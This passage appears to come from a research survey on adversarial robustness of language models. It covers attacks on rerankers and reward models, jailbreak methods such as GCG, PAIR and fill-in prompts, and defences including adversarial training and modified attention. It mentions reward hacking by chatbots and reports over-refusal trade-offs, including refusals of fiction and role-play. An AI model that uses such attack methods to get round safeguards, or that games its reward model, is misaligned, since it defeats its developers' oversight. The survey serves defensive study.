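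Failure is easy to identify in scoring tasks because people have already labelled the test data, marking passages as relevant or irrelevant to a query, or one reply as better than another. An attack succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an edited bad reply outscores the good one. A chatbot can fail in unlimited ways, so researchers have to decide which replies count as harmful.

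Tamber and colleagues used three attacks that edit existing text. The first makes simple edits, inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words at random. The second, HotFlip, swaps tokens and is the only one that needs white-box access. The third takes its replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences, and its results read more naturally. A beam search guided all three. It made 16 variants of each of the 16 best versions so far, scored all 256, kept the best 16 and repeated this up to 512 times.

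Two other attacks insert content. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage or a good reply. It succeeds if the score rises at all, because an irrelevant sentence should never improve a text. Query injection copies the user's query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

The five training methods used simple edits, HotFlip swaps, PGD on the embeddings, inserted content and paraphrases. For most of the altered texts, the program added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

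*w* × max(0, *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))²

Here *s*(*x*) is the score of the original text, *s*(*x*′) is the score of the altered one, and *w* sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25*w*. If the altered version scores 1.8, there is no penalty. Paraphrase training instead pushed the two scores to be equal. A sixth model combined all the methods except paraphrasing, which had given little protection.

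### What carried over

The table gives attack success rates in percent at medium training strength.

| Training | Reranker, HotFlip | Reranker, inserted sentence | Reward model, simple edits | Reward model, HotFlip | Reward model, masked-model swaps | Reward model, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 21.1 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 95.2 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
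| HotFlip | 88.3 | 21.8 | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 20.1 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted content | 100 | 0.20 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 98.3 | 21.1 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combination | 94.5 | 0.32 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against one kind of edit protected fairly well against another, but protection transferred poorly between edits and insertions. Training a reward model on HotFlip swaps cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 73.7%, even though HotFlip chooses tokens with a gradient and simple edits include random typing errors. After a reranker was trained on HotFlip, inserting an unrelated sentence raised its score 21.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% before. Training on inserted content cut that rate to 0.20% but left the reranker no safer against HotFlip.

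Protection carried over more between insertions and edits for reward models. Training them on inserted content also reduced the success of simple edits to 85.0%, a larger improvement than PGD gave. PGD's results matter because much work on language models relies on perturbing embeddings, as PGD does. In these tests, PGD gave modest protection against edits and almost none against insertions, and at two of the three training strengths it made the reward model more vulnerable to inserted sentences.

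Combining the training methods gave the best overall protection. It cut HotFlip's success rate against reward models from 95.3% to 64.7%, slightly better than training on HotFlip alone. Training on a single attack sometimes protected better against that attack, as HotFlip training did for rerankers. Combined training did little harm to performance on ordinary inputs. The retriever and reranker trained this way did slightly better on standard search benchmarks than versions without adversarial training, and the reward model's average accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

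Using a larger model is no substitute for this training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly available family of strong reward models. HotFlip succeeded 86.3% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% against the 3-billion model and 88.0% against the 8-billion model. Inserted sentences worked most often against the largest model.

### When nearly every attack succeeds

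Masked-model swaps still beat the combined reward model 97.0% of the time. The search could score more than 130,000 versions of a single text, so this high rate does not necessarily mean that training achieved nothing. Tamber and colleagues chose a large search budget because a weaker search makes models look safer than they are. With that budget, however, success rates cluster so close to 100% that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

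They therefore also counted the steps each attack needed, recording 512 if it failed. Masked-model swaps needed an average of 48.6 steps against the untrained reward model and 83.1 against the combined one. For the retriever, HotFlip succeeded every time with or without training, but training raised the average from 16.2 steps to 24.2. More steps mean more queries for the operator to notice and more damage to the text, so the count estimates how difficult an attack is even when it always works eventually. The average doesn't show what share of attacks would succeed within a given step limit.

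The 97% figure also probably overstates the problem, because nothing required the edits to preserve the text's meaning. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage was about trees. After 113 swaps, the passage ranked first, but half of it was now strange sentences about coffee, sleep and muscles, so it was arguably no longer irrelevant. HotFlip's output was mostly gibberish, so its successes are more clearly model errors.

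### An attacker that the training did not include

A reward model can also be attacked by the chatbot it helps train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. The chatbot may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of writing better replies, which researchers call reward hacking. None of the five training methods imitated this process, so it is a useful test of whether their protection extends to other attacks.

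Tamber and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some with an ordinary reward model and others with adversarially trained (robust) ones. The copies trained with robust reward models drifted less from their original behaviour. In one setting, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared replies in pairs and judged the reply from the copy trained with a robust reward model better 46.1% of the time and the reply from the copy trained with the ordinary one better 39.9% of the time. The rest were ties.

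This evidence for reduced reward hacking is indirect, because it relies on the drift and on the preferences of a model that may itself be flawed. A more accurate reward model could also produce a better chatbot without being harder to exploit, and the medium-strength version was slightly more accurate on ordinary tests. However, the high-strength version had almost the same accuracy as the untrained model, and its chatbot did about as well as the medium-strength version's. This makes robustness a more likely explanation than accuracy.

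### Chatbots trained in embedding space

The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful reply its developers trained it to refuse. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the experiments. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens, often meaningless, to add to the end of a request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's answers. PAP rephrases the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies.

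The first successful adversarial training against jailbreaks, a method called R2D2, trained on GCG strings and was extremely slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search over tokens with PGD-style shifts *δ* to the embeddings. Their method, CAT, minimises the sum of three terms:

−log P(safe reply | *x* + *δ*) + log P(harmful reply | *x* + *δ*) − log P(normal reply | ordinary request)

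Here *x* is a harmful request, and the search chooses *δ* to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. The first term trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model helpful on ordinary requests, since it could satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything. One training update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

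The shifted embeddings match no real tokens, so any protection against real prompts is a form of transfer. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. A related method made another small model, Phi-3-mini, resist every attack in the main comparison. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, which suggests that the perturbations were responsible. These tests used only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT.

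### Adding paraphrases to the mixture

Later tests found larger gaps. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found in *MixAT* that CAT stopped most GCG strings but was much weaker against fluent rewritings. For half the training batches, their method paraphrases harmful requests with PAP and then searches for a harmful shift around the paraphrases' embeddings. For the rest, it shifts the embeddings of the original requests. The mixture therefore covers the regions around many wordings of a request instead of one.

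The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of the methods tried, including several not shown, got a harmful reply. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests come from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

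| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| CAT | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 10.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 46.8 |

Training on paraphrases alone barely reduced GCG's success, and CAT barely reduced PAIR's. MixAT stopped most attacks of both kinds without training on either, although PAIR somewhat resembled its training data because PAIR and PAP both produce fluent rewritings. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training mixture cut the "any attack" figure from 15% to 5% (six requests to two) and raised the estimated training cost from about $30 to $243.

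The perturbations also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, at least one attack worked on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they generated them against the changing model.

### A new attack on the mixture

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attacked these defences with a language model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the opening of a harmful reply, the model wrote prompts that would naturally lead to it. On a different set of 100 harmful behaviours, the older attacks succeeded on 5% or less against Qwen2.5-14B trained using MixAT with GCG, while the fill-in attack succeeded on 75%.

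Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing training that searches too weakly around each prompt from training that starts with too few kinds of prompt. Shifting embeddings helps with the search but can't make up for missing kinds of prompt. That would explain why a model can resist an elaborate GCG string but still answer the same request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

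The paper's own method, DAT, applies CAT's embedding shifts to prompts from the fill-in model. It reduced the fill-in attack's success on Qwen2.5-14B to 14%, and at least one of the attacks worked on 18% of behaviours. DAT trained on prompts from the same source as the test, so the 14% result isn't evidence that it protects against a new attack. In experiments with Llama-3-8B, training on the fill-in prompts without shifting their embeddings left the model open to Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt and succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Adding the shifts reduced that to zero.

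The choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. A model trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour stopped the fill-in attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective, when both were adjusted to answer harmless requests equally often. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

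### The cost in refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the last column of the table above matters as much as the others. After training with MixAT, Qwen2.5-14B refused about 60% of the harmless requests. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%, so knowledge tests alone would not have revealed the damage. The trade-off was better for Zephyr-7B, which answered 74.0% of the harmless requests after MixAT and 50.8% after CAT, and was also much harder to attack.

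Models may refuse too much because they learn a superficial feature of their training data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most of the harmful requests used to train R2D2 were commands. The resulting model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when the user asked politely. The same flaw made the model less safe, because it also answered politely worded requests for bomb-making instructions.

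Trying harder to stop rare attacks can make a model less helpful. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks used by CAT and MixAT but gave more weight to the prompts with the highest losses. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, ordinary training weights them equally, while one setting of the new method gives the harder prompt a weight of *e*³/(*e* + *e*³), or 0.88. On Mistral-7B, the new method cut the average attack success rate to 20.6%, from 44.1% with a method related to CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut the rate to zero, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions. Another version kept more of the model's helpfulness but cut the rate only from 6.25% to 4.5%.

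Some refusals occur because legitimate requests resemble attacks. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model on attacks that another model had discovered by reinforcement learning, and found that the trained model's unnecessary refusals clustered around fiction, role-play and games, which are also the disguises that jailbreakers use most. The paper defends the refusals as a sensible rule learned from the attacks, but they might still frustrate a novelist using the chatbot.

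Developers can reduce the problem by adding harmless examples that resemble the attacks. When Anthropic trained guard classifiers on every successful attack from an automated search, the classifiers blocked too many innocent prompts, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic then filtered the attacks and added nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous topics. Kang and colleagues took a similar precaution with their collection of 38,000 disguised comments, covering nine kinds of disguise. They altered the non-toxic comments in the same ways as the toxic ones, so that a detector couldn't learn to treat all altered text as toxic.

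### Attacks written by people

An automated attack can make only the kinds of changes its designers thought of. People can draw on sarcasm, slang and knowledge of the world, so some researchers hire them to attack a model, then train the model on the attacks that succeed.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers played a game in which they had two tries to earn each point by writing an offensive message that the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers retrained the model on the messages that fooled it, over three rounds of 1,000 messages each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

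The two collections used noticeably different language. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, but none of the first-round attacks did. Figurative language appeared in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the attacks, and negation in 12% and 23%. The table gives F1 scores for models trained on each collection. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a model catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive, and a perfect score is 100.

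| Test messages | Original model | Trained on 3,000 ordinary messages | Trained on 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original model scores zero on the attacks because the workers kept only messages that fooled it. The other two models trained on equal amounts of extra data, so the difference between their scores comes from the kind of message they trained on. Training on attacks greatly improved performance on similar attacks but lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by about five points. The final model had trained on messages from all three rounds, so its score of 59.9 doesn't measure its resistance to a fourth round. A model trained only on first-round attacks scored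 32.1 on the third round, compared with 12.3 for one trained on the same number of ordinary messages, which suggests that some of the protection carries over to later attacks.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach for hate speech on a larger scale. Over four rounds, trained annotators produced about 40,000 entries, including about 15,000 difficult variations on other entries. Of all entries, 54% were hateful, so the models also saw many harmless texts. Models from later rounds were harder for the annotators to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. The HateCheck result is stronger evidence of transfer than a good score on more texts from the same annotators.

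A filter for rare disasters must be far more reliable than an ordinary moderation tool. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) tested how close training on human attacks could bring a classifier to that goal. The classifier screened a language model's story continuations and had to block any in which someone was injured. Training on successful attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another failure, from 20 to 44 minutes unaided and from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested edits, but they could still beat the classifier in under an hour. Performance on ordinary stories didn't suffer.

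Researchers can also collect attacks that people have already written. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) introduced ANTHRO, a program that gathered more than 600,000 altered spellings from online texts and used them to disguise words. The attack succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. After training on ANTHRO's output, a BERT classifier was more accurate than Perspective on toxic comments that people had disguised. These spellings are more realistic than random typing errors, but the collection includes only tricks that people had already used when it was compiled.

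More recent work pays people to attack large models and lets them adapt to the model's replies. In OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 workers tried to make GPT-5-Mini break instructions that should have taken priority, usually for a shared bounty of $510 per combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts on average against the trained model (52 instead of 33). The workers chose their own attacks, but the tasks were of the same types as those in the training dataset, so the result is better evidence of protection against new wording than of protection in new situations.

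### Broad mixtures and new attacks

Training on a mixture of attacks usually protects against more of them than training on any single one. Combined training gave the best overall protection in the study of scoring models, MixAT stopped rewritings and suffixes that got past narrower methods, and DAT needed both varied prompts and shifted embeddings. Some of the protection extended to attacks missing from the mixture, including PAIR for MixAT and probably reward hacking for the scoring models. *CHASE* also reports broader protection from training on varied learned attacks than on fixed templates. Most of this evidence comes from small open models (at most 32 billion parameters in the MixAT experiments) and tests on 40 to 100 harmful requests.

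The evidence against transfer is that each new family of attacks seems to get past defences trained on older ones. The fill-in attack succeeded 75% of the time against a defence that had reduced the success rate of all the older attacks to a few percent, and HotFlip training did nothing to protect rerankers against inserted sentences. These results are closer to a moderator's situation, because the defender had not trained against the attack being used. But an attack counts as successful in these results if it ever works within a large budget. They don't measure how quickly ordinary users would discover the attack, or how many would have the skill to use it.

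The two sets of results are consistent if protection depends on how closely a new attack resembles one in the training mixture. Random typing errors and HotFlip swaps both corrupt existing words, and PAP and PAIR both rewrite requests in fluent language, but an inserted advertisement has little in common with a misspelling. On this view, a mixture should include at least one example of every known family before adding more of any one. However, the experiments don't show how to predict which attacks will behave as a family. For instance, training on insertions gave the reward models some protection against edits but gave the rerankers none.

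Developers can also accept that gaps will reopen and try to close them quickly. Kang and colleagues continually retrain their toxicity detector as new disguises appear. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models and supplies training data for them. It becomes more capable as their defences improve. It found more working attacks than human testers did on goals and settings that were not in its own training, and OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6. This result is promising evidence that a developer can find many weaknesses before outsiders do. However, the automated attacker may still miss some kinds of attack, and a person needs to find only one of them.

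## Experiments on attention-based designs

Adversarial training usually leaves a network's design unchanged. For defences that change the design, attention is an obvious part to modify, because nearly every current text classifier depends on it.

### How attention combines tokens

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of attention layers. Each layer updates a token's embedding with a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text. It first multiplies every token's current embedding by three learned matrices, which give the token a query, a key and a value. The query of the token being updated and the key of token *j* together produce a score, *s*ⱼ. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

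*a*ⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

The output is *z* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *v*ⱼ is the value of token *j* and *a*ⱼ is its weight. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a misspelling lowers the first word's score to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the second word now has the largest weight. The misspelling also changes the first word's value, so one edit can affect the output through both the values and the weights.

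Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel with different matrices. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each layer then adds the heads' output to the token's earlier embedding, so a token keeps some of its own information even if no other token attends to it.

Researchers claim that attention makes transformers harder to fool than older networks and, separately, that altering the attention mechanism can make them even harder to fool.

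### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested the first claim by changing a single word in each text. It compared BERT with an LSTM, which carries a running summary from each word to the next. The LSTM also had an attention layer on top, so the two models differed in how they built up a word's representation, not in whether they used attention. A third model, a three-layer BERT without pre-training, helped separate the effect of BERT's design from that of its earlier training on large amounts of text.

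The attacks used 100 Yelp reviews that all three models had classified correctly as positive or negative. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| One-word attack | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym from a fixed list | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Any replacement for the word with the highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Any replacement for the most influential word | 79 | 52 | 53 |
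| The same, keeping the sentence's embedding close to the original | 78 | 50 | 53 |

The small BERT was less accurate than the LSTM on ordinary reviews (87.3% against 90.7%) but harder to attack, which suggests that the design itself helped. Pre-training helped further against synonym attacks. The LSTM was also easier to attack in translation and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

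Hsieh and colleagues explain the difference by tracing the effect of one changed word through the network. In an attention layer, the change alters each other word's score for that word, but not the other words' scores for one another. A score changes much only if the other word's embedding points in a particular direction. They prove that if the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, the average change in a score is at most *Cδ*/√*d*, where *δ* is the largest permitted change to the altered word's embedding and *C* depends on the size of the query and key matrices. With hundreds of dimensions, most scores should barely move. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the altered word enters the running summary and affects every word after it. In the experiments, an attack changed the embeddings by an average of 83% of their length in the LSTM and 56% in BERT.

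The proof covers only the scores in one layer, and real embeddings are not evenly spread. In the paper's own plots, the change reached the whole sentence after several layers of BERT. The success rates may also overstate BERT's advantage. Human raters who read the altered reviews from the last attack in the table agreed with the original label 68.8% of the time for attacks on BERT, but only 52.1% for attacks on the LSTM. Many of the LSTM's "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings of reviews whose meaning had changed. If these percentages apply to the successful attacks, BERT made about 34 real errors and the LSTM about 41, a gap that chance could produce with 100 reviews. This estimate is crude because raters also misjudge some unaltered reviews, but it leaves the size of BERT's advantage uncertain.

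The advantage, whatever its size, doesn't make an ordinary transformer robust. An attacker who can change more than one word still succeeds most of the time. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 19.7%. Earlier studies found similar results.

Attention can even be the weak point. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and Zhao (2024) altered the attention scores directly rather than the text. Changing about 1% of the scores made the attack succeed up to 98% of the time. An attacker who can only submit comments could not do this, and the method was meant to probe the mechanism, not as a practical attack. But it shows that a transformer's decision can depend on a small number of scores, which gives designers a reason to look for a less fragile way of combining tokens.

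### Masking the tokens that attract most attention

Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, began by examining where a model attends when an attack succeeds. They collected the five most attended tokens from each of BERT's last six layers, joined them into a short text and ran a classifier on it. On a set of tweets labelled for toxicity, the classifier's confidence differed by an average of 0.53 between tokens from attacked tweets and tokens from the originals. Randomly masking a tenth of an original tweet changed the result by only 0.006. The attacks had shifted attention from words that mattered to the task to irrelevant ones.

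To test whether this shift caused the errors, they replaced the attention weights for the attacked text with those computed for the original, while the value vectors still came from the attacked words. In a BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews, the swap corrected the predictions for about 88% of the texts that had fooled it.

This is good evidence that attention is involved, but the 88% figure needs a baseline, because almost any disturbance restores the correct classification of some attacked texts. Shen and colleagues took texts that had fooled one model and gave them to a second model trained on the same reviews, which classified 42 to 59% of them correctly, depending on the attack. Some of the 88% may therefore reflect how fragile the attacks were.

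A filter in use has no access to the original text, so it can't restore the original attention weights. Dynamic attention instead treats the tokens that receive the most attention as suspect. In each layer, it adds up the attention each token receives from the others across all heads and ranks the tokens by this total. It then multiplies the attention weights of the top *m* tokens by a factor *β* between 0 and 1, where 0 masks them completely. The number *m* varies at random between 10% and 20% of the text's length, with a new draw for every layer and run. Shen and colleagues found that fixing *m* only made the attacker send more queries.

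In one example, an attacker had changed "Great", "Does" and "love" in a favourable review to "Grande", "Ne" and "iike". The review had 36 tokens, so the defence masked between three and seven in each layer. In layer 22 it masked seven, including "Grande", and in layer 24 it masked six, including a fragment of "iike". The model then classified the review correctly. The other masked tokens were mostly punctuation and harmless words, which the model did not need.

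The next table shows how the defence performed against TextFooler on three datasets, in percent. A direct attack queries the model it targets. A transferred attack takes texts that already fooled an undefended copy and sends them to the defended model.

| | Amazon reviews | Toxic tweets | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 93.0 | 93.6 | 98.3 |
| Clean accuracy, defended | 93.1 | 92.1 | 96.7 |
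| Direct attack success, undefended | 47.5 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Direct attack success, defended | 52.9 | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| Transferred attack success, one try | 33.5 | 62.7 | 37.8 |
| Transferred attack success, up to ten tries | 47.5 | 81.5 | 59.5 |

The defence worked well against direct attacks only on spam. On reviews and tweets, attacks succeeded slightly more often, although the attacker needed more queries (651 instead of 379 for a review). The defence was more useful on a version of BERT in which training had adjusted only a small set of added parameters, where it reduced the attack success rate on reviews from 78.5% to 67.3%.

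Random masking helped most clearly against messages prepared on an undefended copy of the model. Attackers who reuse such messages lose about two-thirds of their successes on reviews, but only about a third on tweets. Tweets are short, so masking a tenth or a fifth of the tokens may hide only one or two. Sending the same message repeatedly recovers many of the lost successes, because the random choice of tokens sometimes leaves the altered words unmasked.

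These results suggest that dynamic attention mainly makes successful adversarial texts harder to find and reuse, rather than making the classifier itself more robust. In a further test, Shen and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a tenth of the tokens and counted the texts that a model classified correctly in all 500 noisy copies. With dynamic attention, the count was about 98% of the undefended model's, which is consistent with this interpretation. How far randomness helps against a determined attacker is also a question for other defences. Earlier, *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) reported that random attention weights raised the share of failed attempts for each of the three attacks tested.

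Shen and colleagues also tried two attacks designed around their own defence. One accepted an altered text only if the most attended tokens stayed nearly the same as in the original. The other required attention to be spread almost evenly, so that the altered words would not stand out. On reviews, the transfer success rate rose from 34% with the ordinary attack to 37% with the first adaptive attack and 55% with the second. But far fewer texts met the adaptive attacks' conditions, so overall the ordinary attack got about 16% of reviews past the defence, the first adaptive attack 11% and the second 4%.

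The defence survived these attacks, but they were weak. Each was an ordinary search with an extra rule for rejecting candidates, and that rule could only shrink the set of texts the search would accept. A stronger adaptive attack would use the defended model's behaviour to guide the search.

### Attention as an average that resists outliers

Hou and colleagues took a different approach, based on statistics. Their method, ProAttention, starts from the fact that the usual attention output is the solution to a least-squares problem. It is the point *z* that makes this sum as small as possible:

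*a*₁‖*v*₁ − *z*‖² + … + *a*ₙ‖*v*ₙ − *z*‖²

Here ‖*v*ⱼ − *z*‖ is the distance between a token's value and the output. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*₁(*z* − *v*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*z* − *v*ₙ) = 0. Because the weights add up to 1, this simplifies to *z* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, which is ordinary attention.

Squaring the distances makes the result sensitive to outliers. A token ten units away adds 100 times as much to the sum as a token one unit away, so the minimum shifts towards it. Measurements inside BERT confirmed that successful attacks tend to create such outliers, since the replacement words lay further from the output than the originals had.

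Statisticians have long dealt with outliers by replacing the squared distance with a penalty that grows more slowly. The penalty that worked best for BERT, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), is *d* − *d*²/(2*γ*) for a distance *d* below a limit *γ*, and stays constant at *γ*/2 beyond it. Moving *z* closer to a token beyond the limit therefore doesn't lower the penalty unless the token comes within the limit.

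No simple formula gives the minimum for this penalty, so ProAttention approaches it in steps. It starts from the ordinary attention output and measures each token's distance *d*ⱼ from it. It then multiplies each attention weight *a*ⱼ by

*w*ⱼ = max(1/*d*ⱼ − 1/*γ*, 0)

rescales the products so that they add up to 1, and computes a new weighted sum. The next step repeats this with distances from the new output. Hou and colleagues prove that no step can increase the total penalty. The proof concerns this calculation only and doesn't guarantee that the classifier's decision will stay the same under attack.

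Suppose *γ* is 4 and three tokens with attention weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lie at distances of 1, 2 and 5 from the current output. The multipliers are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Multiplying the weights by these gives 0.3, 0.075 and 0, which rescale to shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the third token loses all of its 30% share of the attention.

If the values are single numbers, with the current output at 0 and the tokens at −1, 2 and 5, the new output is −0.4, compared with 1.7 under ordinary attention. One more step raises the first token's share to 0.92 and moves the output to about −0.76. The method therefore removes the distant token but also gives more weight to whichever token is nearest, which causes problems in larger models.

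### What ProAttention gains and costs

A developer can insert ProAttention into a finished model without retraining it. Hou and colleagues compared ProAttention with other defences on AG News. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| FreeLB | 94.2 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
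| Adversarial training on the test attack | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| ProAttention | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| ProAttention with adversarial training | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Without any training, ProAttention did about as well as FreeLB. Adversarial training beat ProAttention against three of the four attacks, but the comparison favours adversarial training because the developer trained a separate model on each attack and tested it against that same attack. Combining the two defences gave the best results against all four attacks. Under TextFooler, the combination scored 56.8%, nearly 15 points more than adversarial training alone, so the two defences seem to stop partly different attacks.

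The attacks queried the defended model, so these gains don't come merely from adversarial texts failing to transfer, as many of the gains from dynamic attention did. But they vary between models. For RoBERTa, ProAttention raised accuracy from 13.0% to 24.4% under TextFooler but only from 32.5% to 34.3% under TextBugger.

The extra steps take time whenever the classifier runs. The next table gives the average running time on AG News and the accuracy with *γ* set to 4.

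| Steps | Time (ms) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary BERT) | 6.14 | 94.2 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 9.04 | 93.9 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 11.67 | 93.7 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 14.34 | 93.2 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 17.33 | 93.7 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 19.89 | 93.6 | 39.2 |

The 39.2% figure is for five steps, which make the classifier more than three times slower. Three steps protect nearly as well and take a little over twice the original time. Adversarial training adds no such delay, so a busy platform might prefer it, while one that can't retrain its model might accept a slower filter.

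The loss in clean accuracy was small on AG News but larger elsewhere. On RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ProAttention raised the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 7.9% to 28.2% under TextFooler. The same setting lowered clean accuracy from 62.5% to 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

On the large language model LLaMA, MCP lost too much ordinary accuracy to be useful. Hou and colleagues attribute this to its effect at short distances, where it reweights tokens that are not outliers, as in the example above. For large models they recommend the Huber penalty, which is quadratic up to a distance *δ* and linear beyond it. Tokens within *δ* keep their original relative weights, while a token at a greater distance *d* has its weight multiplied by *δ*/*d*. This preserves ordinary performance better than MCP does but never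 removes an outlier completely. On BERT, its accuracy under TextFooler was only 24.2%.

### Attackers who know about the altered mechanism

TextFooler and the other attacks in these tables predate ProAttention, so none of them was built to defeat it. Hou and colleagues directly compared attacks designed to defeat a defence with attacks that were not. They used GCG, a gradient-based search for jailbreak suffixes, against Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

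Suffixes made for ordinary Vicuna worked on it 91.8% of the time, but on Vicuna with the Huber penalty they worked only 21.8% of the time with *δ* set to 0.3 and 1.8% with *δ* at 0.1. Most of this protection disappeared when GCG searched for suffixes against the defended model itself. With *δ* at 0.3 and the largest search budget tested, the success rate was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary Vicuna. Across all budgets, using the best of three settings for each, the defence lowered the success rate by an average of 10.4 percentage points.

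The comparison shows that the difference between 91.8% and 1.8% mainly measures how badly old suffixes transfer to an altered model. It concerns chatbots rather than classifiers, so it doesn't show how much of BERT's gain on AG News would remain under a similar attack.

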